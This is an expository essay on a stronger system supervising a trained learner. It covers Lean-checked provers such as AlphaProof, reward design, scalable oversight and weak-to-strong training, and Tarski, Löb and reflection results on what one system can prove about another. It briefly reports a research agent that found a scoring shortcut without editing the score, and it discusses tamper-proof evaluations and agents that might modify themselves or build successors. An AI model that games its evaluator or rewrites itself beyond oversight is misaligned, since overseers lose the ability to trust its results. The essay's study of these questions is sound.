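# Hierarchical Oversight of Learned Systems by a Stronger Supervisor

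## What it means for a stronger system to supervise a learner

In hierarchical oversight, one system, the supervisor, judges the work of another, the learner. The supervisor defines what counts as a correct result and accepts, rejects or scores each result the learner produces. The learner acquired its behaviour through training. No programmer specified what it should do in each case, and people can rarely predict from its internal numbers what it will do next. People use hierarchical oversight when they want a trained system's output without having to trust how the system produced it. It is used in automated mathematics, vehicles and aircraft, and the training of language models.

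The clearest example comes from mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A user writes a mathematical statement and its proof as two formal objects, and Lean mechanically checks whether the proof establishes the statement. AlphaProof's neural network reads the current state of a proof (the available hypotheses and the goals still open) and proposes a tactic, a short command that changes this state. Lean runs the command and returns the new state. Once no goals remain, the tactics have built a "proof term", a data structure that holds the whole argument from axioms to conclusion, and a small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks it. For the theorem that "P and Q" implies "Q and P",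 the term is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in swapped order. The kernel confirms that this function has the type the theorem requires.

Here the network is the learner and Lean is the supervisor. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, taking two to three days for each. Provers have improved a great deal since. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, connected general-purpose language models to Lean through a simple loop of attempts and error messages. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the loop solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems. Lean's kernel still only checks proofs and cannot find them.

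### What the supervisor supplies

A supervisor may supply a correctness condition, a checker, heuristics and binding rules. The software around these provers supplies all four.

The correctness condition states what makes a result correct. In Lean, it is the formal theorem statement, read under Lean's logic, and a correct result is a proof of exactly that statement from the permitted axioms. The checker, here Lean's kernel, applies the condition to a particular result. Either can be wrong while the other is fine. When Moalla and colleagues ran their system on Formal Conjectures, a library of research conjectures written in Lean, it produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in the early 2000s. The formal version lacked a hypothesis, so the disproof was valid but refuted a statement nobody had intended. *Maestro* (2026), a paper on coordinating several provers,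 notes that acceptance by the kernel establishes a result "under the stated assumptions and axioms", and somebody still has to read those assumptions. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates informal mathematics into Lean, uses Lean to certify that the translation is well-typed and free of gaps, and a separate judge to check two further properties.

Heuristics are guidance on where to look or what to try. The h1 loop compiles every edit the model makes, returns the errors and open goals, and offers a search over Mathlib, the large shared library of results already proved in Lean. A misleading hint wastes time and money, but it can't get a wrong proof accepted, because the kernel checks the proof regardless of how the model came to write it.

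Binding rules restrict what the learner may do. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets an unfinished proof compile. It is useful for drafting long arguments, but a proof that relies on it doesn't establish the statement. AlphaProof's environment rejects any tactic whose result relies on the placeholder. The validator in h1 compares the finished proof with the original statement and rejects placeholders. It also rejects added assumptions, because a prover could otherwise prove any statement by assuming it.

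This division of roles is older than neural theorem proving. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton built a hierarchy of learning "managers" to find a goal in a maze. Each manager orders the sub-manager below it to move in some compass direction or to search the current area, and rewards it for carrying out the order. Managers have "absolute power" over these rewards and must know when a task counts as done. Under a principle that Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding, a sub-manager is rewarded for obeying even when the order was a mistake, and gets nothing for disobeying even if it happens to achieve what the manager needed. The sub-manager therefore learns to meet the condition its manager set, even if that condition is wrong. This does little harm in the maze, because a manager that gives bad orders is punished by the level above and learns to give better ones. A mathematician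 who formalizes a conjecture wrongly has no such level above to correct the mistake and has to rely on other people, who may not read the statement carefully.

### How verdicts train the learner

A learner chooses its outputs using a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible next step in each situation. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that outputs with good verdicts become more probable.

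The simplest method is to select accepted outputs and train on them. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) did this with a language model that writes whole Lean proofs. It generated 16 proofs for each statement, checked them all with Lean, kept one accepted proof for each statement that had any, and trained the next version of the model on the collection. It then repeated the cycle with the new version. Checking one round of proofs took about 10 hours on 8,000 processors. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) also used failures. It labelled each goal the search had visited as positive if the search proved it and negative otherwise, then used the labels to train a second function that estimates which goals are worth pursuing.

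Reinforcement learning replaces selection with a number, the reward. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, score a proof *Y* as *g*(*Y*) = 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. The model writes a group of proofs for the same theorem, and each proof receives an "advantage", its score relative to the group:

*A* = (*g*(*Y*) − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

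Suppose the model writes four proofs and Lean accepts one. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the accepted proof has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected proof about −0.58. The update makes the steps of the accepted proof more probable and those of the rejected proofs less probable. If Lean rejects all four, every score equals the mean, so the scores don't show which attempt came closest. Kim and Yun therefore add a score for each step. Lean identifies where a proof first goes wrong, and the tactics before that point get one value while the failing tactic and everything after it get another. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, the extra scores modestly raised one prover's success rate, from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem. On the harder ProofNet benchmark, they made no difference to the same prover with the same number of attempts.

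AlphaProof uses a different reward, −1 for every tactic, so an unbranched proof of five steps earns −5 and one of nine steps earns −9. An attempt ends when Lean has verified a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. The network learns a policy and a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. The search uses this estimate to identify branches that look short. The designers added the preference for short proofs, which has nothing to do with correctness. A reward can include such preferences, and a learner trained on it picks them up too.

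A language model produced the training problems by translating roughly 1 million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. An unfaithful translation is the kind of error that made the Poincaré disproof useless as mathematics, but Hubert and colleagues note that it still makes a usable exercise, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove the statement as written.

All of this requires many verdicts. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) gives the usual reason for using formal proof, which is that checking a proof takes little compute, so the kernel's verdicts can serve directly as rewards. No kernel can check proofs in ordinary language, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model to grade them. It adds a second check, "meta-verification", because the grader reported flaws that did not exist. Training alternates between improving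 the grader and using it to improve the prover. The supervisor is then also a trained system with errors of its own, and training on its verdicts favours whatever it accepts. This is one way reclassification can happen, where an incorrect result comes to count as correct, or a correct one as incorrect.

### Four senses of "stronger"

"Stronger" can refer to at least four different advantages, and a supervisor seldom has all of them, so it sounds odd to call the Lean kernel stronger than a network that solves Olympiad problems.

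Logical strength is a property of formal theories. One theory is stronger than another if it proves everything the other proves and more. Standard set theory is stronger than Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and it proves that Peano arithmetic is free of contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this about itself unless it is contradictory. Lean's logic, a type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions, can be ranked this way. A neural network has no fixed list of axioms, so the comparison does not obviously apply to kernel and prover. It does apply when both levels of a hierarchy reason in formal systems.

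A supervisor has more information when it has facts the learner lacks, as an examiner has the answer key. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work on a research problem and removed the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes. A remote server that could not have done any of the research compared the agents' predictions with the labels and sent back a score.

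Most people take a stronger supervisor to be a more skilled one, such as a large language model grading a small one or a specialist marking a beginner's work. Extra computing time can substitute for skill up to a point. DeepSeekMath-V2 used extra computation on verification to label proofs that were increasingly hard to verify, then trained the grader on those labels.

Authority means that the learner cannot overwrite the verdict or alter the procedure that produces it. It depends on how engineers connect the two systems, not on how intelligent either one is. The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows why this matters. One agent, asked to train a model that predicts whether a piece of code is right, found that it could run the code against tests and read off the answer. Scoring on a remote server prevents an agent from editing its score, but it did not prevent this shortcut, because the agent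 never altered the scoring. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work, concludes that automated researchers (AARs) need "evaluations that the AARs can't tamper with", together with human inspection of their methods.

The kernel has authority over the prover but far less skill. This is enough because checking a complete formal proof is much easier than finding one. A large model that grades a small one has more skill than the small model, but that skill is no protection if the small model can edit the file that stores the grade.

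A supervisor can be more skilled than an agent and still lack the information it needs to judge the agent's work. *Informed oversight*, an Arbital article on rewarding an agent for work that one cannot fully see, gives an example. A weak agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over part of its grid. The smarter supervisor can also solve the puzzle, but most of its solutions disagree with the fragment, so it cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to any full solution. A natural remedy, given in a comment on the page, is to reward the agent for showing its justification, which here is the rest of the grid. Lean similarly requires every prover to provide the entire proof.

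### The opposite case: a weak supervisor over a strong system

Much of the literature on AI oversight assumes a supervisor less skilled than the system it oversees, and usually calls the problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, about using limited human oversight more efficiently in training, and a 2022 one by Bowman and colleagues, about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists the main proposals. In amplification, the supervisor builds an answer to a hard question out of answers to easier ones. In debate, two strong models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model trains on labels from a weak one. *Weak Critics Make Strong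 Learners* (2026) gives the weak model the smaller task of criticising the strong model's answers, which the strong model then revises.

Results so far are mixed. Wen and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision itself, with a half-billion-parameter model as the teacher and a four-billion-parameter model as the student. They measured the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within the noise.

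*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a contest and rates the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent in the contest itself wins about one time in eleven. The paper estimates how often a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a somewhat stronger model, would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and about 10% for catching hidden flaws in code, and both rates fell as the gap widened. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

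Judged by skill alone, Lean is also a weak supervisor of a strong system when it checks AlphaProof's proofs. The difference from weak-to-strong training is whether the learner should ever depart from its supervisor's judgments. A weak teacher's labels are often wrong, and weak-to-strong training succeeds when the student departs from them where they are wrong. But if Lean's kernel rejects a proof, the prover has failed to prove the theorem. In a supervising hierarchy, the supervisor sets the condition for correctness, and the learner should not try to improve on it.

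The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the correctness condition and on whatever protects it. Can one system define correctness for another without paradox, and what can it then prove about the weaker system? Can it offer hints and impose rules that change how the learner searches without changing which results are correct? Can anything stop a learner rewarded for accepted results from finding wrong results that are accepted? Does the arrangement still work outside mathematics, in driving or conversation, where there is no kernel to check results and the correctness condition may be little more than an engineer's best guess?

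## Defining truth for one system inside a stronger one

One system can define correctness for another without paradox if it states the definition in a stronger language than the one the definition applies to. The logician Alfred Tarski established this for truth, the correctness condition for statements, in a monograph published in Polish in 1933 and in German in 1935 (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Semantic Theory of Truth*). His less technical *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944) calls the language under discussion the object language and the language used to discuss it the metalanguage. In a supervising hierarchy, the learner writes its results in the object language, and the supervisor states in the metalanguage what makes them correct.

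The terms "object language" and "metalanguage" are relative. Defining truth for a metalanguage requires another metalanguage above it. A supervisor may therefore be able to define truth for statements one level down but not for its own.

Tarski's test of a good definition uses sentences such as this one: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The quoted words name a sentence, and the unquoted words describe snow. The general pattern is

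"P" is true if and only if P,

and a definition of truth is adequate if every instance of the pattern follows from it. If the object language is not part of the metalanguage, a translation of P goes on the right-hand side. The pattern itself isn't the definition. Each instance explains the truth of a single sentence, and most languages have infinitely many sentences, so the definition has to yield all the instances from a few clauses.

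### The definition for a small language

Suppose a cup, a plate and a spoon lie on a table. The cup and the plate are white, and the spoon isn't. A small language for describing them has two names, *a* for the cup and *b* for the plate, but no name for the spoon. It has one predicate, W, for "is white", as well as variables (*x*, *y* and so on) and the words "not", "and" and "every".

Tarski first defined satisfaction, a relation between objects and formulas, and used it to define truth. The truth of "every *x* W*x*" can't be defined from the truth of its part W*x*, because W*x* is neither true nor false until *x* stands for something. It also can't be defined as the truth of every sentence that replaces *x* with a name, because some objects may have no name. Here W*a* and W*b* are both true, but "every *x* W*x*" is false because the spoon, which has no name, isn't white.

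Let an assignment *s* give each variable one of the three objects. A name stands for the same object under every assignment. Satisfaction then has one clause for each way of building a formula:

- *s* satisfies W*t*, where *t* is a name or a variable, if and only if the object that *t* stands for is white.
- *s* satisfies "not φ" if and only if *s* does not satisfy φ.
- *s* satisfies "φ and ψ" if and only if *s* satisfies φ and *s* satisfies ψ.
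- *s* satisfies "every *v* φ" if and only if φ is satisfied by *s* and by every assignment that differs from *s* only in what it gives to *v*.

A variable is free in a formula if no "every" governs it, and a sentence is a formula without free variables. A formula is true if and only if it is a sentence and every assignment satisfies it.

Under this definition, the sentence "not every *x* W*x*" is true because every assignment satisfies it. If we change any assignment *s* so that *x* stands for the spoon, the changed assignment does not satisfy W*x*, because the spoon isn't white. By the clause for "every", *s* does not satisfy "every *x* W*x*", so by the clause for "not", *s* satisfies "not every *x* W*x*". Using the same clauses but no information about colours, we can also show that the sentence is true if and only if not everything on the table is white, which is the instance of Tarski's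 pattern for this sentence.

The requirement that a truth be a sentence is easy to overlook. Every assignment satisfies "not (W*x* and not W*x*)", but the formula has a free variable, so it is not a sentence. Corcoran and Weber point out in *Tarski's Convention T* that the monograph's definition contains this requirement, although Tarski remarks elsewhere in the monograph that the corresponding condition "is not essential". The monograph's definition has the same structure as the one above, but it is for a language about classes of individuals, with "is included in" as the only predicate.

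### Why a language cannot define its own truth

The small language can describe cups and plates but not its own sentences. Suppose instead that a language can name each of its own formulas and describe simple operations on them. If ordinary logic holds in that language, and it has a predicate "true" for which every instance of Tarski's pattern holds, then a contradiction follows.

1. Define the diagonal of a formula with one free variable as the sentence that results from putting the formula's own name in place of the variable. The diagonal of "*x* is short" is "'*x* is short' is short".
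2. The language can describe this operation, so it contains the formula "the diagonal of *x* is not true". Call this formula N.
3. Let λ be the diagonal of N. Putting N's name in place of *x* gives "the diagonal of N is not true", so this sentence is λ.
4. The diagonal of N is λ itself. Therefore λ holds if and only if λ is not true.
5. By Tarski's pattern, λ is true if and only if λ holds.
6. Therefore λ is true if and only if λ is not true.

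Tarski's 1944 version is closer to the ancient liar paradox. It uses a sentence, printed on a certain line of a certain page, to the effect that the sentence printed on that line is not true. He adds that the argument doesn't need to rely on where the sentence is printed, and the diagonal argument doesn't.

Arithmetic is one language that meets the conditions. Logicians give each formula a code number, so finding the diagonal becomes a calculation on numbers. As the encyclopedia article *Tarski's undefinability theorem* notes, every computable set of numbers has a defining formula in arithmetic, and so does the set of codes for provable sentences, but the set of codes for true sentences does not.

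### What "essentially richer" requires

Tarski found that a metalanguage can define truth for an object language only if its logic is "essentially richer". The small language shows why the extra strength is needed. Its clauses explain satisfaction for long formulas in terms of satisfaction for shorter ones. One can turn them into an ordinary definition by saying that *s* satisfies φ if the pair (*s*, φ) belongs to the relation that obeys all the clauses, but this definition refers to a whole relation. In arithmetic, variables stand for single numbers. A single number can encode a formula, or the values an assignment gives to the variables in it, but it can't encode an arbitrary infinite set, and the satisfaction relation contains infinitely many pairs. A metalanguage for arithmetic therefore needs variables that stand for sets of numbers, which set theory provides. Tarski describes the general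 requirement either as variables of a higher logical type or as axioms for classes more comprehensive than any whose existence the object language can establish.

A metalanguage needs more than a larger vocabulary to define truth for its object language. It usually has names for the object language's sentences, which the object language itself lacks, but the object language may be able to imitate those names, as arithmetic does with code numbers. If it can imitate the whole metalanguage, the liar argument applies again. By this standard, having ten times as many parameters doesn't make one neural network essentially richer than another, because both may write in the same languages.

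One can do without the extra strength by adding "true" to the metalanguage as an undefined word and laying down axioms for it. Tarski saw nothing wrong with this, but preferred a definition because it explains truth in terms that are already clear and gives some guarantee against contradiction.

### What a supervisor gains

Suppose a learner writes sentences of arithmetic and its supervisor works in set theory. The supervisor can define truth for every sentence the learner could write. Any two adequate definitions pick out the same sentences as true, so the meaning of "true" is fixed. No formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences, so the learner can't state the supervisor's correctness condition, or any equivalent one, in arithmetic.

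This protection is weakest where a supervisor can use it, because a definition of truth doesn't provide a method for finding out what is true. For example, the definition makes Goldbach's conjecture true if and only if every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which leaves infinitely many cases to check. No program can decide the truth of every arithmetical sentence. If one could, the set of true sentences would be computable, so a formula of arithmetic would define it, and the liar argument would produce a contradiction.

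If a supervisor can apply a correctness condition mechanically to every result, then arithmetic can express that condition, and so can a learner that writes arithmetic. Lean's kernel, for example, checks whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. This check is computable, so a learner could write out the whole rule. The undefinability theorem can therefore prevent the learner's language from expressing a correctness condition only when no program can apply that condition in every case.

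Tarski drew the same contrast between truth and proof. Defining provability takes only simple logical devices, which the object language usually already has, but defining truth takes more. Truth and provability therefore can't coincide, and if everything provable is true, some truths must be unprovable. Tarski's later article *Truth and Proof* describes this as the liar paradox reappearing in formal languages as a constructive argument. Kurt Gödel had already published the result in 1931.

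Many supervised tasks don't need a richer language. The small language describes three objects, so a program can evaluate "every" by checking each of them. If a language has finitely many sentences, we can list the conditions under which each is true. Even a language that can't define truth for all of its own sentences may define it for a large part of them. Azriel Levy showed that set theory can define truth for its own sentences up to any fixed level of logical complexity. A learner that only faces problems below such a level could express correctness for all of them in its own language.

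Tarski's theorem is about what formulas can define, so a richer metalanguage doesn't give a supervisor authority over a learner. It isn't clear that it matters much whether the learner can express the condition it is judged by. Being able to write down Lean's rule for proofs doesn't let a learner change that rule, and knowing it would probably help the learner. A learner that can't express truth might still be able to tamper with its scores.

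### Whether a network's outputs have a truth condition

Tarski's method applies to sentences that already mean something. Corcoran and Weber quote him as writing that for formal systems whose signs have no meaning attached, the problem of defining truth "is not even meaningful". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also did not explain how expressions get their meanings. Field writes in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* that Tarski was giving a semantics for languages that mathematicians had been writing in for years.

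A neural network's outputs don't come with a fixed meaning. If a network in a car outputs 0.3, the number might be a steering angle, a probability that a pedestrian is near, or a score with no unit. The output can be right or wrong only after an engineer chooses what it means. AlphaProof's outputs have a definite meaning because Lean interprets them as tactics under published rules. English text falls in between. It has meaning, but Tarski held that truth can be defined only approximately for natural languages, because nobody has specified exactly which expressions are sentences and which of them one may assert. One can replace part of English with a similar formal language, but then somebody has to judge whether the replacement is faithful.

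Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, argues from Tarski's theorem and related results by Rosser and Löb that some logical tasks stay unsolved in any sufficiently expressive generative system, however large it grows. The argument assumes that a formal theory represents the system's reasoning, and that a larger system's theory contains the smaller one's. Tarski's theorem applies to the formal theory used to describe a trained network, and that theory may not fit the network itself, which may contradict itself or answer the same question differently on different days.

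### Kripke's alternative

The liar argument depends on both ordinary logic and a language that contains its own truth predicate. Tarski excluded the predicate from the language, while Saul Kripke, in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), kept it and allowed some sentences to have no truth value.

Kripke's construction starts with a language whose words have settled meanings and adds a predicate "true", which is initially undecided for every sentence. "Snow is white" comes out true in the first round, but "'Snow is white' is true" has no value yet. In the next round, "true" applies to every sentence that came out true in the round before and does not apply to those that came out false. "'Snow is white' is true" then comes out true, and further rounds settle sentences about that one.

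For compound sentences, Kripke mainly used rules from the logician Stephen Kleene. "P and Q" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise has no value. "Not P" has no value if P has none. "Every" works like a long "and". Under these rules, later rounds never reverse a value. If the process continues through infinitely many rounds and beyond, it therefore reaches a point where another round changes nothing. At such a fixed point, "'P' is true" has the same value as P for every sentence P.

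The sentence λ from the proof never gets a value, which blocks the contradiction. From outside the language, we can see that λ isn't true, but we can't state this within the language because the sentence "λ is not true" has no value either. Nor does "λ is true or λ is not true", so the law that every statement is either true or not true no longer holds generally. A contributor to the forum thread *Tarski’s truth sentences and MIRI’s AI* reports a similar complaint from a paper on the definability of truth, that in Kleene's logic it is hard to judge which statements are undefined because the answer also comes out undefined.

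There is also more than one fixed point. "This sentence is true" has no truth value at the smallest fixed point, but it is true at some others and false at others. Tarski's pattern leaves no such choice for the languages it covers. A supervisor that used Kripke's construction to share one language with its learner would have to choose a fixed point, and it would need a separate metalanguage to report that a result was neither correct nor incorrect. Kripke acknowledged that his construction did not entirely eliminate Tarski's hierarchy. The construction also doesn't help compute verdicts, because the sentences it makes true include all the truths of arithmetic.

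### Passing general facts down: Weyhrauch's FOL

A metalanguage can be useful without defining truth. Richard Weyhrauch's *Prolegomena to a Theory of Mechanized Formal Reasoning* (1980) describes FOL, a program for building and checking proofs in first-order logic. Users could set up several theories, each with its own language and facts. They could also attach programs to some of a theory's symbols, so that FOL could compute values instead of deriving them. One of the theories, META, described the formulas and proofs of the others.

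Suppose a user has to solve many equations such as 3*x* + 2 = 11. In the arithmetic theory, each one needs its own derivation from the axioms. In META, the user can instead prove a general fact about formulas: for every equation of this form, a certain calculation finds the solution, and the statement giving that solution is a theorem of arithmetic. FOL then applies this fact to the particular equation, runs the calculation, and enters "*x* = 3" in the arithmetic theory as a consequence of the equation. Weyhrauch used the term "reflection" for this link between the levels, which turns a theorem about the lower theory into a step that one can use inside it.

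The metatheory here is about what the object theory can prove, so the undefinability theorem is no obstacle. If META's facts are right, every result obtained through reflection already had a proof in the object theory, and reflection only saves the user from writing it out. If META contains a false claim about what is provable, reflection may add a false theorem to the object theory without any ordinary check there. META is therefore part of the trusted base, the parts of the system that must work properly for the verdicts to be right. FOL had no trained component, but a supervisor could pass inference steps to a learner in the same way, and would then be responsible for their correctness.

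### Whether a learner would move up by itself

So far the learner has stayed in the language it was given. Abram Demski, a researcher who wrote about logic and artificial general intelligence, once expected such systems to move beyond it. His blog post *Truth and AI* (2012) reprints a 2010 mailing-list message in which he withdrew an earlier worry about Tarski's theorem. He had worried that, because of the theorem, no AI system could represent the meaning of its own representations. Stronger logics allow faster reasoning and shorter notation, so he expected most systems to notice the benefits and drift towards stronger logics in the procedures they used, even if the change had no justification in their official logic. In the worst case, a system could act on the outside world to modify itself or build a successor.

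For a supervisor, this would mean that the learner's language might not stay weaker. But if the learner moved up to set theory and defined truth for arithmetic there, its definition would be the same as the supervisor's or equivalent to it. The learner's language would then be as strong as the supervisor's, but the same sentences of arithmetic would still be true.

By 2012 Demski doubted that the move would happen unprompted. His example is an agent that predicts its observations with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the world moves among a finite number of unseen states. Such a model can't count or keep track of brackets nested to arbitrary depth. Suppose the agent also has a stack, a memory where it can place symbols and later remove them. A machine with a stack can match brackets. But the agent takes an action only when its model predicts a benefit. Storing a symbol helps only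 when the agent retrieves it, possibly much later, and the model is too weak to predict that far ahead. *Truth and AI* therefore concludes that "reasonable systems may reject obvious-seeming self-improvements, due to lack of imagination."

Demski ran no experiment, and the argument depends on the agent planning each action with its own model. An agent that sometimes stored symbols at random, and repeated whatever later earned a reward, might learn to use the stack without predicting its value. One respondent in *Tarski’s truth sentences and MIRI’s AI* similarly pointed out that people invent new languages without first working in a richer one. The respondent expected AI systems to gain richer languages too, but thought that a single additional layer, using inexact and probabilistic methods, would be enough.

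The question is less pressing for current language models than it was in 2012, because they don't start with a weak logic that they would have to outgrow. Their training text includes set theory, and the models that write Lean proofs already work in a logic much stronger than arithmetic. A supervisor can still accept only submissions in a weaker object language, but the learner can use any language to work out what to submit.

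## What a supervisor can prove about the learner and about itself

A supervisor that works in set theory can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. It can't prove the same of its own theorems unless set theory is contradictory, and then the proof would be worthless, because a contradictory theory proves every statement. This limit follows from two theorems of logic.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

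Let *T* be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Arithmetic can encode proofs as numbers, so *T* can express the statement "*T* proves *P*", written here as Prov(*T*, *P*). A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so the consistency of *T* is also a statement that *T* can express:

Con(*T*) = not Prov(*T*, 0 = 1)

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, assuming that it is consistent. With ⊢ for "proves" and ⊬ for "does not prove":

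if *T* is consistent, then *T* ⊬ Con(*T*)

A supervisor usually wants more than consistency. It wants to know that if a theory proves *P*, then *P* is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little of this a theory can prove about itself:

if *T* ⊢ (Prov(*T*, *P*) → *P*), then *T* ⊢ *P*

Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it can prove 2 + 2 = 4 anyway. If it can't prove Goldbach's conjecture, it also can't prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true".

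Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, note that Löb's theorem is in effect Gödel's second theorem applied to a slightly larger theory. The derivation is short:

1. Suppose *T* proves that if *T* proves *P*, then *P*.
2. Add "not *P*" to *T* as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that *T* does not prove *P*.
3. If *T* does not prove *P*, then adding "not *P*" to *T* causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
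4. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent.
5. So "not *P*" contradicts the axioms of *T*, which means that *T* proves *P*.

### Why proven trust runs only downward

Set theory can define truth for arithmetic, and it uses this definition to prove that Peano arithmetic is trustworthy. Each axiom of Peano arithmetic is true, and each rule of inference preserves truth, so every theorem is true by induction on the length of proofs. Set theory therefore proves Prov(Peano arithmetic, *P*) → *P* for every arithmetical sentence *P*.

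This argument doesn't work for set theory itself, because by Tarski's theorem set theory can't define truth for all of its own sentences. Löb's theorem rules out any other argument within set theory for the same conclusion, even one that doesn't mention truth. Peano arithmetic, the weaker system, can't prove that set theory is consistent either. Set theory proves everything that arithmetic does, so it would then prove its own consistency, which would contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

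Logical strength doesn't by itself make a supervisor reliable. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is added. The resulting theory is logically stronger than Peano arithmetic, but a supervisor that reasoned in it would wrongly conclude that a learner using Peano arithmetic had contradictory axioms. A supervisor's proofs are only as reliable as its axioms, and it can't establish by its own proofs that those axioms are reliable.

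Two systems at the same level also have trouble trusting each other. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes an agent that knows with certainty that another agent reasons correctly in a certain formal system. If the first agent uses the same system, it still can't act on the other's conclusion without repeating the whole verification, even though it knows the result. To fix this, Weaver adds a predicate for "assertible" to arithmetic, and he argues that a sound system of this kind effectively verifies its own soundness. Löb's theorem still applies to the enlarged system, so the verification has to use the new predicate and can't consist of proving "if *P* is provable, then *P*" for every *P*.

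The same difficulty affects common models of ideal reasoners. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) considers logics in which an agent knows every theorem, knows the consequences of what it knows, and, whenever it knows something, knows that it knows it. If such a logic also allows sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem holds with knowledge in place of proof. Many standard logics also assume that whatever the agent knows is true, or that it never believes a contradiction. Either assumption, combined with Löb's theorem, makes the logic inconsistent. A supervisor that knows its own knowledge to be sound may therefore be impossible. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

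### Adding trust as an axiom

A theory can't prove its own reliability, but people can add it as an axiom. Logicians call such axioms reflection principles. Local reflection for *T* adds, for each sentence *P* separately,

Prov(*T*, *P*) → *P*

Uniform reflection does this for formulas about an arbitrary number *x*:

for every *x*, if *T* proves φ(*x*), then φ(*x*)

Uniform reflection is stronger. *T* may prove φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, each by a different proof, without proving that φ holds for every number. If one can show that all these proofs exist, uniform reflection yields the general statement.

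The enlarged theory can certify *T*, but it can't certify itself, so one can repeat the step. Alan Turing studied such sequences in his doctoral thesis. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) describes the simplest one, which adds only consistency:

*T*₀ = *T*, and *T*ₙ₊₁ = *T*ₙ + Con(*T*ₙ)

If *T* is sound, each theory is strictly stronger than the one before, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The stages can be numbered by ordinals, which continue the count past the finite numbers. Stage ω, the first infinite ordinal, combines all the finite stages, and stage ω + 1 follows it.

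In a sense, a supervisor could reach any truth by climbing far enough. Turing proved that any true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical test" is provable at some version of stage ω + 1, where the versions differ in how a program lists their axioms. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. Suppose a program lists the axioms of stage ω by adding the consistency statements one at a time, testing the conjecture on the next even number before each addition. If it ever finds a counterexample, it adds the statement that the whole list is consistent. Stage ω + 1 has an axiom that this list is consistent, and the conjecture follows from this axiom. If there were a counterexample, the list would include a statement of its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. Since the list is consistent, no counterexample exists.

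This proves Goldbach's conjecture if the conjecture is true, but gives nobody a reason to believe it. The program lists the ordinary axioms of stage ω only if it never finds a counterexample, so one must already know that the conjecture is true to trust the list. Pakhomov and colleagues explain that Solomon Feferman's 1962 extension of the result also depends on axiom lists of this kind. Turing had conjectured that repeated local reflection would reach every true sentence of arithmetic. Feferman refuted this, but showed that repeated uniform reflection does reach every one. Uniform reflection can even prove all of them along a single route through the ordinals. However, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that such routes are too complex to pick out even with a definition of the form "there is a set of numbers such that". It also notes that Feferman himself stressed how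 little the results add to what anyone can know.

A supervisor can still take a few ordinary steps up the sequence of theories, and after each step it can certify the theory it just left. But it takes each step because it trusts the old theory, and it couldn't justify that trust within the old theory.

### Tiling agents

Being able to trust only weaker systems causes no difficulty as long as every supervisor oversees something weaker, but it becomes a problem if a system has to approve a replacement as strong as itself. LessWrong's short reference article *Tiling Agents* calls this problem the Löbian obstacle, and says that an agent "tiles" if it produces successors that share its form and goals.

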